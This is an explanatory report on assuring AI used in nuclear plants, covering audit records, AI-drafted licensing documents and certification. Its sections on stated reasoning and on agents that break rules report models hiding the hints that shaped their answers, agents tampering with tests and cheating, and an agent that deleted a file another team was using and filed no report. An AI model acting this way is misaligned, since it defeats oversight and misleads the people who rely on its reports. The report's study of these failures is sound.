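A program can enforce limits on some parts of an AI's advice. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), researchers asked an assistant based on GPT-4o to guide a test facility from idle to power. It recommended changes in 5% steps with 30-second pauses. A conventional program could reject any step above 5%, but it would accept a series of small steps in the wrong direction. A plant could further restrict an assistant to choosing among approved procedures. This would rule out invented instructions, but the assistant could still choose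 the wrong procedure.

Automatic checks can also miss errors in engineering analysis. *AutoSAM* (2026) describes an AI agent that prepares input files for SAM, a code the NRC uses in licensing to calculate heat and coolant flow in reactors. The agent first lists each value with its source in an intermediate file, which a person must approve before the agent produces the final input. Software can reject a negative pipe diameter, but it could accept 0.36 metres where the drawing gives 0.30, because both values are plausible. That error would make the pipe's flow area in the calculation 44% too large, and only someone who compares the value with the drawing would notice it.

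Bloomfield and Rushby accept that conventional software cannot check everything. Where it can't, they suggest using a different AI system as the checker, if developers can show it is more reliable than the one it monitors. Showing this again requires measuring an AI component's reliability, which is difficult, and both systems may have learned the same mistake.

### People as guards

For most of the AI now in plants, the safeguard is a person who reads the output before acting on it. The independence formula applies to people too. Suppose an assistant gives wrong answers 2% of the time and a reviewer misses one error in 20. If these failures are independent, one answer in 1,000 is an error that the reviewer misses. If a tenth of the assistant's errors come from an outdated manual that the reviewer also trusts, the reviewer misses all of those, and the rate rises to nearly three in 1,000.

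People also change how they check as they get used to a system. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that staff may become complacent, or may distrust an AI system and second-guess its decisions. Complacency can make the gain from a better assistant smaller than its error rate suggests. If errors fall from 5% of answers to 0.5%, but reviewers who rarely see one now miss half of them instead of a tenth, undetected errors fall only from 0.5% of answers to 0.25%.

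Little is known about how often nuclear staff would miss errors. The Idaho project that plans the Purdue tests had completed remote rod movements by March 2026, but Agarwal listed demonstrations with human operators as not yet started. The testbed researchers conclude that their assistant can improve operators' decisions without replacing human judgement. They base this partly on the cautious advice it gave during the start-up, but that advice doesn't show whether an operator would notice bad advice. *NuHF Claw* (2026) proposes software that simulates an operator's thinking to predict reaction times and spot overload before a mistake happens. Researchers would have to compare those predictions with the behaviour of real crews before anyone could rely on them.

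A plant could test its reviewers by inserting known errors into an AI assistant's answers and counting how many they catch. It would need a safeguard to withdraw any error that someone is about to act on. If reviewers caught all 59 inserted errors, the plant could claim with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5% of errors of that kind. The test would have to run during ordinary work, because people check more carefully when they know they are being tested. It would also need repeating, since complacency develops over months.

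The regulators suggest supporting people with conventional software, training, displays that show the AI's uncertainty, and alarms for questionable performance. They also want plants to keep minimum qualifications for jobs that AI assists. An operator who takes over from a failed AI does so at a difficult moment and may not have done the task by hand for years.

### One model at many plants

When many plants share a model, its failure can be much worse than its average error rate suggests. Suppose 60 plants each have a 1% chance a year of a serious error from their AI. If the errors are independent, the fleet averages 0.6 a year, and five or more plants would have one in the same year only about once in 3,000 years. If all 60 use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the average is still 0.6 a year, but all 60 plants have the error together, on average one year in a hundred. The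 experts and spare parts that would normally help one plant would then have to serve 60, and a regulator might have to shut many plants at the same time.

Each plant's own safety case could miss this, because the risk at any single plant hasn't changed. Someone has to assess the fleet as a whole, and a supplier such as Atomic Canyon or an industry body such as INPO is better placed to do that than one operator.

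A shared model also has an advantage, since an error found at one plant can be corrected at all of them. Suppliers can keep much of that benefit and reduce the risk by releasing each new version to a few plants first, while the others keep the old one. Sixty plants running a version for a month would accumulate five plant-years of experience, but a fault that appears only in a rare accident would probably go undetected. Staggered releases also delay urgent corrections, so plants would need a quick way to switch the AI off and work without it.

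## What records would let an outsider audit an AI system?

A plant that wants to withdraw a faulty model has to know which version it was running and which decisions relied on it. It passes an audit if an outsider who knows the field but wasn't there can establish from the records alone what the system was, what went into it, what came out, who relied on the result and whether the rules allowed that.

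### From the test to a list of records

| What the outsider has to establish | Records that would settle it |
|---|---|
| What the system was | Model version and a digital fingerprint of the weights; data sources and the checks on their quality; training runs; settings and standing instructions in force that day |
| What went into it | The whole prompt; every retrieved passage, with its revision number; messages from other AI agents |
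| What came out | The unedited output, the time, and every action the system took |
| Who relied on it | Human edits; the name and qualification of whoever approved the result; where the result went next |
| Whether the rules allowed it | Approved uses and procedures on that date; approvals of changes; incident reports |

Nuclear quality rules already call for many of these records when software performs a safety function. Prompts and retrieved passages are newer kinds of record, and a plant can easily lose them because staff may not think of a question typed into a search box as a quality record.

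The outsider also needs to know that nobody rewrote the log afterwards. A logging program can give each entry a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one,

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁),

where H is the function that computes the fingerprint. Changing an entry from March then changes every later fingerprint. If the plant sends its latest fingerprint to the regulator each month, anyone can detect a change to an older entry. This doesn't stop somebody from logging a false entry in the first place.

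### One entry in a defect report

Suppose an ultrasonic inspection finds a flaw in a pipe weld. The plant's AI assistant retrieves the inspection file and the acceptance procedure, then drafts an entry: the flaw is 2.1 mm deep, the limit under Procedure 14 is 3.0 mm, and repair can wait. An engineer corrects a spelling mistake and signs. Two years later, an outside auditor selects this entry for review.

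The first checks pass. The stored inspection file gives a depth of 2.1 mm. The log identifies the engineer, who held the right qualification. Plant rules let the assistant draft entries if a qualified person approves them.

Then the auditor tries to identify the model that wrote the draft. The log has only the product's name, and the vendor updated the model behind that name in the same week without telling anyone. Researchers have this problem too. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested the open model DeepSeek-R1 through a commercial service and got 74.8% on a measure for which an earlier team had reported 39%. He suggests the likely reasons are that his test prompts were more explicit, his scoring was broader, and the service may have updated the model, but he can't say how much each contributed.

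A vendor could let a plant know when the model has been updated by attaching a version identifier to every answer. The plant could also check by asking the model the same 100 questions every morning. If an update changes 3% of answers, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of the 100 will change. But the check works only if the model otherwise gives the same answer to the same question.

An auditor who resubmits a saved prompt often gets a different draft, such as one that now recommends a repair. A language model usually picks each piece of text at random from the likely candidates. Engineers can make it always pick the most likely one, but servers process many requests together, which can cause small rounding differences that change a close choice. If each piece has a 99.9% chance of coming out the same, a draft of 300 pieces will be identical only 74% of the time.

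The plant has to keep the AI system's original draft because nobody can reliably regenerate it. If the vendor has kept the old version of the model, rerunning the prompt can still show how typical the draft was. If an engineer approved a draft that recommended no repair, but the old model recommends a repair in 18 of 20 reruns, the draft was atypical, and the plant should look for other atypical drafts that were approved.

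Finally, the auditor opens Procedure 14, whose current revision accepts flaws of only 1.5 mm in this weld. If the log contained only a citation, the auditor couldn't tell whether the limit had changed since or the assistant had been wrong. But the log also contains the passage itself, from the revision in force at the time. Its 3.0 mm limit applies to carbon steel, and this weld is stainless, so the assistant was wrong. Software could have confirmed that the passage contains the 3.0 mm figure, but someone had to read the page to see that the limit didn't apply to this weld.

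Experienced readers miss even cruder errors. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that found more than 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The papers' authors and several reviewers had overlooked them.

### AI-written code under NQA-1

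NQA-1, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' quality-assurance standard for nuclear facilities, has about 150 requirements for software, which are stricter for programs that matter more to safety. Bhave and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory wrote rules for using AI coding agents under this standard. A coding agent is a language model that can read, write and run code. They tried the rules on TMAP8, an open-source program that calculates how tritium moves through materials. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that fusion plants would use as fuel.

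The rules are in a file, AGENTS.md, which developers store with the code and give to the agent at the start of a session. Every code change must link to a record of its purpose and state how much AI contributed. The session log also goes into the repository, and automated tests run on every change. The person who directed the agent counts as the author and is responsible for the content. Another person must review the change, and an AI reviewer cannot replace them.

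The developers then used agents to add two comparisons with published experiments. In the first, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to reproduce a published model of tritium escaping from an irradiated ceramic as it heats up. Radiation creates defects that trap tritium. Heat repairs the defects, which releases the tritium at a rate k·C, where C is the trapped amount and k depends on temperature. The agent left this release term out of the model because the published paper was ambiguous about it. Human review and extensive testing found the omission, which Bhave and colleagues say automated checks alone had missed.

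The second comparison had no published model to copy, so an agent running on ChatGPT 5.4 helped develop one. It simulates deuterium, a form of hydrogen, leaving tungsten with a thin oxide layer. The model took about 70 recorded changes to develop and matched the main experimental trends. But when the developer asked the agent to read data points off a graph, it ignored some and made up others without expressing doubt, so people had to read the points by hand.

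In long sessions, the agents also overlooked written rules. Bhave and colleagues therefore recommend that a script attach the session log whenever a developer submits a change, so that attaching it doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction. They also found that AI-written summaries of the logs shortened or obscured some of the agents' decisions. An auditor who read only the summaries would be misled, so the raw logs must be kept.

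Bhave and colleagues chose comparisons with known results because they expected errors to show up in them, but the ceramic case gives some reason to doubt that. The developers adjusted eight parameters to fit the experiment, which cut the error from 23.1% to 9.2%. With the published values for k, roughly half the defects would disappear by the time the sample reached 900 kelvin, but with the adjusted values fewer than 1% would. The term that the agent had omitted therefore makes almost no difference to the final curve after the adjustment. If nobody had noticed the omission, the same adjustment could probably have hidden it.

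The review was independent only in a limited sense, because one co-author submitted the ceramic case and another merged it into the code. That satisfies NQA-1, but neither co-author is an outsider. But the code and logs are public, so anyone can repeat the audit, which a power plant could hardly allow.

Bhave and colleagues see little value in putting AI models under version control, since the same version can give different outputs. They would only record which version a developer used. That seems insufficient, because an auditor could rerun a preserved version twenty times to estimate how often it makes a certain mistake, even if no two outputs matched.

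### Why a model's stated reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. An auditor might want to treat this text as the grounds for the answer, like an engineer's worked calculation.

Researchers plant hints to test whether a model's written reasoning accurately explains its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the answer, so an accurate account would mention it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and six types of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning for 69.7% of 10,276 switched answers, with individual models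 ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. A second scoring method gave 82.6% overall, so the figure depends on how acknowledgment is scored.

Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, 53.9% of those that cited a professor's opinion, and 35.5% of those that said the model had chosen the same answer before. Plant files contain many expert opinions and earlier conclusions. If the assistant retrieves last year's report, which accepted the same flaw, it may repeat that conclusion and present a fresh calculation as the reason.

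An AI model's final answers are worse evidence than the reasoning before them. Using a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts and 28.6% of final answers. For one OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A plant would lose most of this evidence if it stored only the answers or if its vendor withheld the reasoning.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects other kinds of mismatch. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, added 36 and 59 partly by looking up a memorised pattern for numbers of about that size. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues also had a language model sort 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought, and it classed 217 as depending on the text to reflect how the model that wrote it works.

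However, Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites several studies in which models built to reason were more faithful than others. The written reasoning is therefore probably better evidence of how a model did a long calculation than of how it reached a judgement it could make in one step.

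An auditor with access to the same version of the model can test the stated reasoning. In the weld example, the auditor could remove last year's report from the saved prompt and rerun the model. If the conclusion changes, the report influenced it, even if the stated reasoning doesn't mention it. The auditor could also replace a step in the reasoning with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, that step probably didn't matter.

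### Agents that break the rules

Some AI systems act as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps with little supervision. They sometimes cheat, for instance by tampering with the test that decides whether they succeeded. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts as cheating any action that a task's rules forbid or that falls outside its scope. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI regards these rates as minimums because its monitor may have missed cases.

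When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Reasoning text can therefore show that an agent cheated but can't show that it didn't. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so this record may also be getting less useful.

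In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published broader figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

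These rates depend heavily on the test. On the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheating probability of 11%, nearly three times its Gray Swan rate, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. None of the tests involved nuclear work. The rates matter little for a document search and more for an agent that closes work orders or writes code that has to pass a check.

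*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A plant that relied on agents to write their own logs would have no record of such an action, so the computer system that the agent runs on should log every command.

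The log should also include whatever an agent reads from other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In the first round, before agents could see their teammates' work, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a cheat the checker had accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. An auditor who found one bad entry would need to trace which other agents had read it.

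### Secrecy, security, storage and staff

Vendors treat weights, training data and standing instructions as trade secrets. A vendor can still give a regulator a cryptographic hash of the weights, which can later prove which version was in use without revealing how it works. Training records are harder to protect because an auditor has to read them. The NRC already reviews trade secrets that it keeps out of public documents, and it could treat training records the same way. Independent critics and other plants would then have to rely on the regulator's judgement, and the regulator would need people who can assess such records.

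Logs can also be a security risk, since prompts and retrieved documents may reveal where a plant is vulnerable. Running the model on the plant's own computers keeps the logs on site. It also prevents silent updates, because the plant holds the weights. But the plant then has to maintain the system itself and usually do without the strongest models, whose vendors don't release the weights. Developers who release weights rarely release the training data too. The OLMo models from the research institute AI2 are an exception, with public data, code and weights. In Young's test, the larger OLMo model acknowledged 81.0% of the hints, the third-best result of the 12.

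A plant that prefers a vendor's service can ask the vendor to promise not to change the model for a set period. This also preserves the model's faults, so the contract should specify who decides when a correction justifies a change. It should also require the vendor to report faults it finds elsewhere. US suppliers of safety-related parts have a legal duty to report serious defects, but that duty would not normally cover an assistant with no safety function.

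A log of a thousand requests a day at 100 kilobytes each would reach about 1.5 terabytes in 40 years, which fits on one disk. Bhave and colleagues suggest keeping full logs only for recent work and simplified or compressed versions of older ones. Lossless compression would be fine for a plant, but simplification could remove the passage an auditor needs. Keeping an old model in working order for decades is harder than storing its logs, because it may need software and processors that nobody sells any more.

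At ten minutes per entry, reading one day's thousand entries would take 167 hours. Reading a random sample of 299 entries a year would take about 50 hours. If none of the sampled entries is faulty, the plant can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the year's entries are. Such a sample could easily miss a single serious error, so entries about safety equipment need a separate, complete review.

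### A complete record of a mistake

In the weld example, a version number, a frozen model and the right passage on file would have let an auditor find the mistake two years later, and let the plant search for every other entry that applied the carbon-steel limit to stainless steel. The entry would still have been wrong when the engineer signed it, and the flaw would have stayed in the pipe for those two years.

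An audit can also approve an answer that faithfully follows a faulty source. The agent that worked on TMAP8 followed the published paper, including its gap. The reviewer knew enough physics to notice the gap, but the session log would have been just as complete if the reviewer had missed it.

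## What has to be assured when AI drafts the safety documents?

The assistant in the weld example drafted one entry in a defect file. Developers and laboratories now use similar software to draft the documents regulators use to decide whether a reactor may operate. A wrong number in one of these documents can spread into test procedures, operating limits and training. The people who sign it may also know less about the plant than if they had written it themselves.

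### What a licence application is for

A licence application describes a reactor and argues that its design keeps the risks under control. The NRC asks what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be, and the answers must give reasonable assurance of adequate protection for the public. British operators make the same kind of argument in a safety case.

Engineers also find out whether a safety argument holds by writing it. To state how much air may leak from a containment building during an accident, an engineer needs to know which accident sets the limit, how much radioactive material would be in the air and what the dose calculation assumes about ventilation. If the calculation assumes two fans and the drawings show one, she will probably notice while she is writing. Someone who copies the limit from another document learns none of this. The UK's Safety Assessment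 Principles require operators to demonstrate "effective understanding and control of the hazards", so an inspector looks for that understanding as well as a correct document.

### One chapter in one day

On 26 March 2026 the US Department of Energy (2026) announced that Gordian, an AI tool from the company Everstar, had produced a 208-page licensing document in one day, a job that usually takes a team four to six weeks. The project also involved Microsoft and the Idaho and Argonne national laboratories.

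Gordian converted a preliminary documented safety analysis, already written by specialists, into the form that the NRC expects from commercial applicants. The Department uses this type of analysis to authorise its own test reactors, and this one covered a generic high-temperature gas reactor, a hypothetical design. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the result was chapter 5 of an application, so press reports of a complete licence application overstated it. Experts had also written instructions for each step, telling the software to cite its sources, meet each section's requirements and check its own work. Neither account says how long they spent writing them.

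One expert then checked the chapter for accuracy, gaps, consistency and grammar, and judged it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document" (a first version). Gordian also listed information that the source documents lacked.

It was reportedly weak at distinguishing a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. In the earlier pressure example, the vessel is safe if the reactor trips before 170 bar, but the plant might normally run between 150 and 158 bar. A draft that gave 170 bar as the top of the normal range would let operators use up the whole margin. As with the weld limit, software that only checked for a citation would accept the mistake.

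The Department did not publish an error count or say how long the expert spent checking. It also did not report timing a team on the same chapter, so the figure of four to six weeks is a general estimate. A rubric for grading Gordian's output was still in development.

### Errors in the Idaho drafts

Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, say much more about errors. Their team at Idaho National Laboratory used a pre-release Microsoft program, running on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, to draft the opening chapter of a safety analysis for the same generic reactor, housed in a test facility called DOME.

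The design document limited the containment's leak rate to 5,500 cubic centimetres a second at test pressure. One draft gave 10,500, which no source document supported. The dose outside a building rises roughly in proportion to the leak rate, so a containment that passed a test against the wrong limit could release almost twice as much as the safety analysis assumed.

Nuclear safety analysts who reviewed the chapter found other errors. It described boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which this reactor does not use, and mentioned an output of 600 megawatts for a facility that can host at most 20 megawatts. It left out important numbers, partly because the search software could not read tables or figures. It also contained leftover instructions and fragments of the AI agents' conversations with one another.

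Any specialist would question a 600-megawatt microreactor. The wrong leak rate is plausible, so a reviewer would have to look it up.

Newer models did better on the one section the team compared. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 out of 5 on all four criteria, while GPT-5.2 averaged 3.3 and the Microsoft tool averaged 2.5. Both newer models gave the correct leak rate. One section is not enough to estimate how often they would make such a mistake in a full application.

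The reviewers estimated that the draft would save about half the time of writing the chapter by hand, but nobody timed it. An evaluation plan by Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), also titled *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, had called for stronger tests, in which independent experts would compare the AI's draft with DOME's approved, human-written analysis and Energy Department staff would conduct a mock review. The case study reports neither and explains that the approved analysis followed an older template with a very different structure. The Idaho team nevertheless treats the 50% saving as demonstrated and plans to use the tool for its next test facility.

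### Agents that question each other

After an applicant submits its documents, the NRC sends formal questions, called requests for additional information. The review of NuScale's design produced more than 4,000 of them. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI agents for the applicant and the regulator handle much of this exchange directly.

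Each agent would sign its messages and label them as public or confidential. A neutral computer would store every message in a log where any alteration could be detected, while each side kept its own private files. The applicant's agent would answer simple factual questions immediately. If its answers revealed a real gap, the regulator's agent would draft a formal request, which a named official would have to sign before it took effect. Technical statements would need a traceable source, because a hallucination, once signed, would stay in the record permanently.

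To design the protocol, Dave and colleagues had a language model classify 1,236 documents from NRC reviews of advanced reactors. It classified 95% as not delayed by outside causes, such as missing NRC guidance or vendor data. They see this as an opportunity for automation, but a question can still need weeks of engineering analysis even when nothing outside is delaying it.

They tried the protocol in a mock review of PRO-AID, the Argonne fault-diagnosis software. In one exchange, the applicant's agent admitted that the test reports had not undergone an independent quality review, and the regulator's agent drafted a formal request. In another, the agents settled two rounds of questions in under two minutes. The applicant's agent stated that a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate and a 100-second window would raise fewer than one false alarm a day. A day has 864 such windows, so a 1% rate would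 produce about nine false alarms. A further filter might explain the difference, but the regulator's agent never asked about it, and the matter is logged as resolved.

Dave and colleagues project that the protocol would cut the cost of a review by 50–77% and shorten it from 42 months to 15. They start with a cost of $89 million, based on 4,000 questions at an average of 89 hours each and $250 an hour, and subtract the share of labour they assume agents would take over. The table gives their middle scenario.

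| Type of question | Share of questions | Hours per question today | Share of labour automated (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 12% | 2 | 95% |
| Standard | 24% | 12 | 85% |
| Complex | 57% | 120 | 72% |
| Novel | 7% | 240 | 55% |

The assumed shares average 69% when weighted by hours, and the projected saving is 68%. The two figures are just as close in the other two scenarios, so the projection mostly reproduces the model's assumption, which draws on studies of consultants and programmers.

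The 15-month estimate depends on how fast people can check the agents' work. The model assumes experts clear 12.5 complex answers and three novel ones a day. If they worked at half that speed, the same formulas would give about 20 months.

### How the NRC uses AI in its own work

The NRC has no such protocol in operation. The NRC's *How We Are Using AI* listed four uses in January 2026. Two were in service: SimplifAI, a chatbot that answers staff questions from NRC documents, and Microsoft's Copilot, for routine office work. The other two gave staff access to commercial models or tested them. The agency states that AI does not replace professional judgement or legal interpretation.

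The NRC's chief data officer, Basia Sall, told FedScoop that the agency has more AI uses than its inventory lists because it groups them, and that most are pilots (*NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests*, 2026). She said the tests of outside models used only public data. By November the NRC described a larger ambition, including "strengthening the review of complex license applications".

SimplifAI runs on an OpenAI model, as the Idaho drafting tool did. If applicants and reviewers come to rely on related models, both may overlook the same error.

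### The objection from Guerra and Khlaaf

Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, argue that generative AI should not write licensing documents at all. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Licensing exists so that the people responsible for a plant's risks understand and control them. The documents are a means to that end.
2. A language model can write text that looks compliant but contains subtle errors, omissions or misreadings of safety standards and dose limits.
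3. People tend to trust a machine's output, so even experts will find it hard to spot such errors in convincing text.
4. A review careful enough to overcome this would probably take longer than writing the document without AI.
5. An organisation that delegates the work also gives up knowledge, ownership and accountability, which its safety culture needs.

They add that a model with access to sensitive design data could leak it and so help the spread of nuclear weapons.

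The evidence for the second and fourth steps is becoming dated. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a 2024 test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly, and a 2025 trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. Recalling facts is harder for a model than summarising documents it has been given, and the newer models in the Idaho comparison summarised well. Guerra and Khlaaf also overstate the risk when they write that the "most minute mistake" in licensing can have catastrophic consequences. Some mistakes can, but a misnumbered figure will not hurt anyone, and plants have several layers of protection.

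Better models do not remove the concern in the third step, because reviewers who rarely find an error may check less carefully. The first and fifth steps would apply even if the model made no mistakes. Engineers who only skimmed a flawless application before signing it would be poorly prepared to run or modify the plant safely.

Guerra and Khlaaf also rely on a 2025 literature review by Graydon and Lehman at NASA. The review found no study that compared the costs of different ways to produce or assess safety arguments, and none that measured how automation affects the people who supervise it. Supporters of AI drafting therefore lacked the evidence they needed, as did anyone who claimed that it would cost more than it saved.

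### AI drafts and experts decide

The Department of Energy describes its principle as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, told Cowboy State Daily that AI gets "between 70 and 90% of the way there" and that the expert is ultimately responsible. He said faster drafting leaves more time to develop and test safety measures. A Department spokesperson said Gordian can flag missing or inconsistent information that several rounds of human review might overlook.

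The March demonstration gives this reply some support. Specialists had analysed the generic reactor before Gordian began, so the software did not replace the work that Guerra and Khlaaf most want to protect. Converting a finished analysis into another format is much safer than asking a model which accidents a new reactor could suffer.

The time saving also looks plausible. If each of the 208 pages contains ten statements to check against a source, at three minutes each, one person would need 104 hours, or about two and a half weeks. At ten minutes each, the check would take almost nine weeks, which could still be less work than a team does in four to six weeks. For a conversion like this one, Guerra and Khlaaf are therefore probably wrong that careful review would take longer than writing. But the estimate doesn't include the time needed to find what is missing from the document, which requires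 a reviewer who knows the plant.

The laboratories provide much less evidence about error detection. The Idaho reviewers caught many errors, but nobody knows how many they missed. Gordian's list of gaps has the same limitation, since the Department did not report whether anyone searched for gaps the software missed.

Incentives can also weaken the review. The applicant benefits from a faster draft immediately, whereas a missed error may not be found for years. Managers who have promised a one-day draft will be tempted to shorten the review too, and US licensing deadlines add to the pressure. A company could protect review time by setting the number of hours before it sees the draft.

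Laura de Sousa Oliveira, who leads the Wyoming fuel project, raised a longer-term difficulty. Her group came to trust its AI tools by testing them on calculations with known answers, but she does not want students to use them while they are learning the methods. Today's expert reviewers learned partly by drafting documents, so if AI does the drafting, their successors will need to learn some other way.

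### Bloomfield's proposal to assure understanding

In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) considers what reviewers know. He thinks safety cases were already drifting towards paperwork for its own sake, and that automation could speed this up. He also warns that people often believe they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. He proposes that organisations should have to demonstrate their understanding.

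He follows the philosopher Catherine Elgin in defining understanding as the ability to use what one knows about a subject, for example to explain, predict or act. Understanding can rest on simplified models if they are true enough for the purpose, but evidence has to connect them to reality, and people must be ready to revise them. An engineer who understands a leak limit, and can't merely recite it, could say what would happen to the dose if the limit doubled, and might well notice a figure of 10,500.

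Bloomfield proposes two documents. An Understanding Basis would argue that the people involved in a particular decision understand enough to make it. It would set out the evidence, simplifications and remaining doubts, and include deliberate pauses that make reviewers question the reasoning. Each person with a role in the decision would also write a Personal Understanding Statement explaining what they understand, how they know it and what they still doubt.

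A language model could write a convincing Personal Understanding Statement too, so the tests that Bloomfield suggests matter more than the documents. Reviewers might be tested with plausible but flawed AI output, asked to retell a formal argument as a coherent story, or asked to defend their conclusions without AI help. An oral examination on the plant would also test their understanding and be hard to fake.

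He worked on a DARPA project that developed software to assemble safety arguments from formal rules, but he calls the work on understanding preliminary. He has mapped Elgin's ideas onto an existing method for structuring safety arguments and listed ways automation could fail. Trials are still to come, and he has not yet settled how the new documents would relate to an ordinary safety case.

### A trial that could settle it

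The dispute is largely about how well people review and understand documents they did not write, and researchers could measure both. They could take a safety analysis with known answers and have specialists write one version of a chapter and AI another. They would plant the same errors in both, such as a doubled leak rate, a safety limit given as an operating range and a missing accident. Each reviewer would be randomly assigned one version to check, with or without AI help. The researchers would record the hours spent drafting and reviewing, and the share of planted errors found. Afterwards they would take the documents away and question the reviewers about the plant.

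Such a trial need not be very large. To have an 80% chance of telling a detection rate of 80% from one of 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about 290 chances to find an error. Thirty reviewers per group with ten planted errors each would provide that many, but the trial would need somewhat more because errors found by the same person are not fully independent.

Comparing the errors two reviewers find also gives a rough estimate of how many unplanted errors remain. If one finds 20 errors and the other 15, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. Together they found 23, so about two remain. The estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see, and those are the errors that worry Guerra and Khlaaf.

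No laboratory or regulator appears to have published such a trial for nuclear licensing documents. The Energy Department plans a grading rubric and an AI agent that checks drafts against NRC guidance, but neither would measure how well human reviewers catch errors. The department's next phase offers a better opportunity for a trial, because Gordian is to work on approved safety analyses that companies volunteer. Those analyses already have accepted answers, and the people who wrote them could take part in the comparison.

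## What would a certification regime for nuclear AI contain?

No regulator, standards body or testing company appears to certify AI for nuclear use. Tools such as NIVA and Gordian reach their users through contracts and the buyers' own approvals. Certification would let later buyers rely on an authorised body's decision instead. The NRC did something close to this in 2000, for software that estimates what a plant's gauges should read.

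### Who decides now

The NRC licenses plants, certifies standard reactor designs and approves changes to licences, but it doesn't generally approve pumps or computers as products. The operator, or a supplier working under a nuclear quality programme, qualifies each item for a particular function, for example by showing that a pressure gauge still works in the heat and steam of an accident. In Britain the ONR grants a site licence, and the operator's safety case has to justify the equipment. Either regulator would consider an AI component as part of a particular plant.

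Commercial testing companies certify industrial controllers against IEC 61508, and since 2022 the NRC has let plants use such certificates as part of the evidence for commercial digital equipment. These certificates would not help much with a neural network, because IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at the top three of its four safety levels.

The NRC's evaluation of a topical report is the closest thing to a certificate for a method. An industry group or vendor submits the method once, NRC staff evaluate it, and any plant can then cite the evaluation in its own application. Dennis lists the 2000 evaluation of gauge monitoring and a later technical review of the same methods as precedents for reviewing AI.

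### The gauge-monitoring precedent

Safety gauges drift, so US plants have traditionally recalibrated all of them at every refuelling outage. Fewer than 5% need any correction, according to the NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*. Recalibration exposes technicians to radiation, and they sometimes put a good gauge out of adjustment.

Software can check the gauges while the plant runs. It learns from past data how pressures, temperatures and flows move together, estimates what each gauge should read, and flags any gauge that strays too far from its estimate. *On-Line Monitoring for Calibration Extension* (Hines, 2009) lists auto-associative neural networks among the methods under review. Such a network is trained to reproduce a whole set of readings through a narrow middle layer, which forces it to learn how they are related.

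EPRI asked the NRC to let plants calibrate one gauge from each redundant set per outage, plus any that the software flagged, as long as every gauge was calibrated at least once every eight years. EPRI's *On-Line Monitoring Technical Specification Instruments* (2002), which reprints the NRC's evaluation, estimates that a typical four-loop Westinghouse plant could then calibrate as few as 23 of its 67 suitable channels in each fuel cycle.

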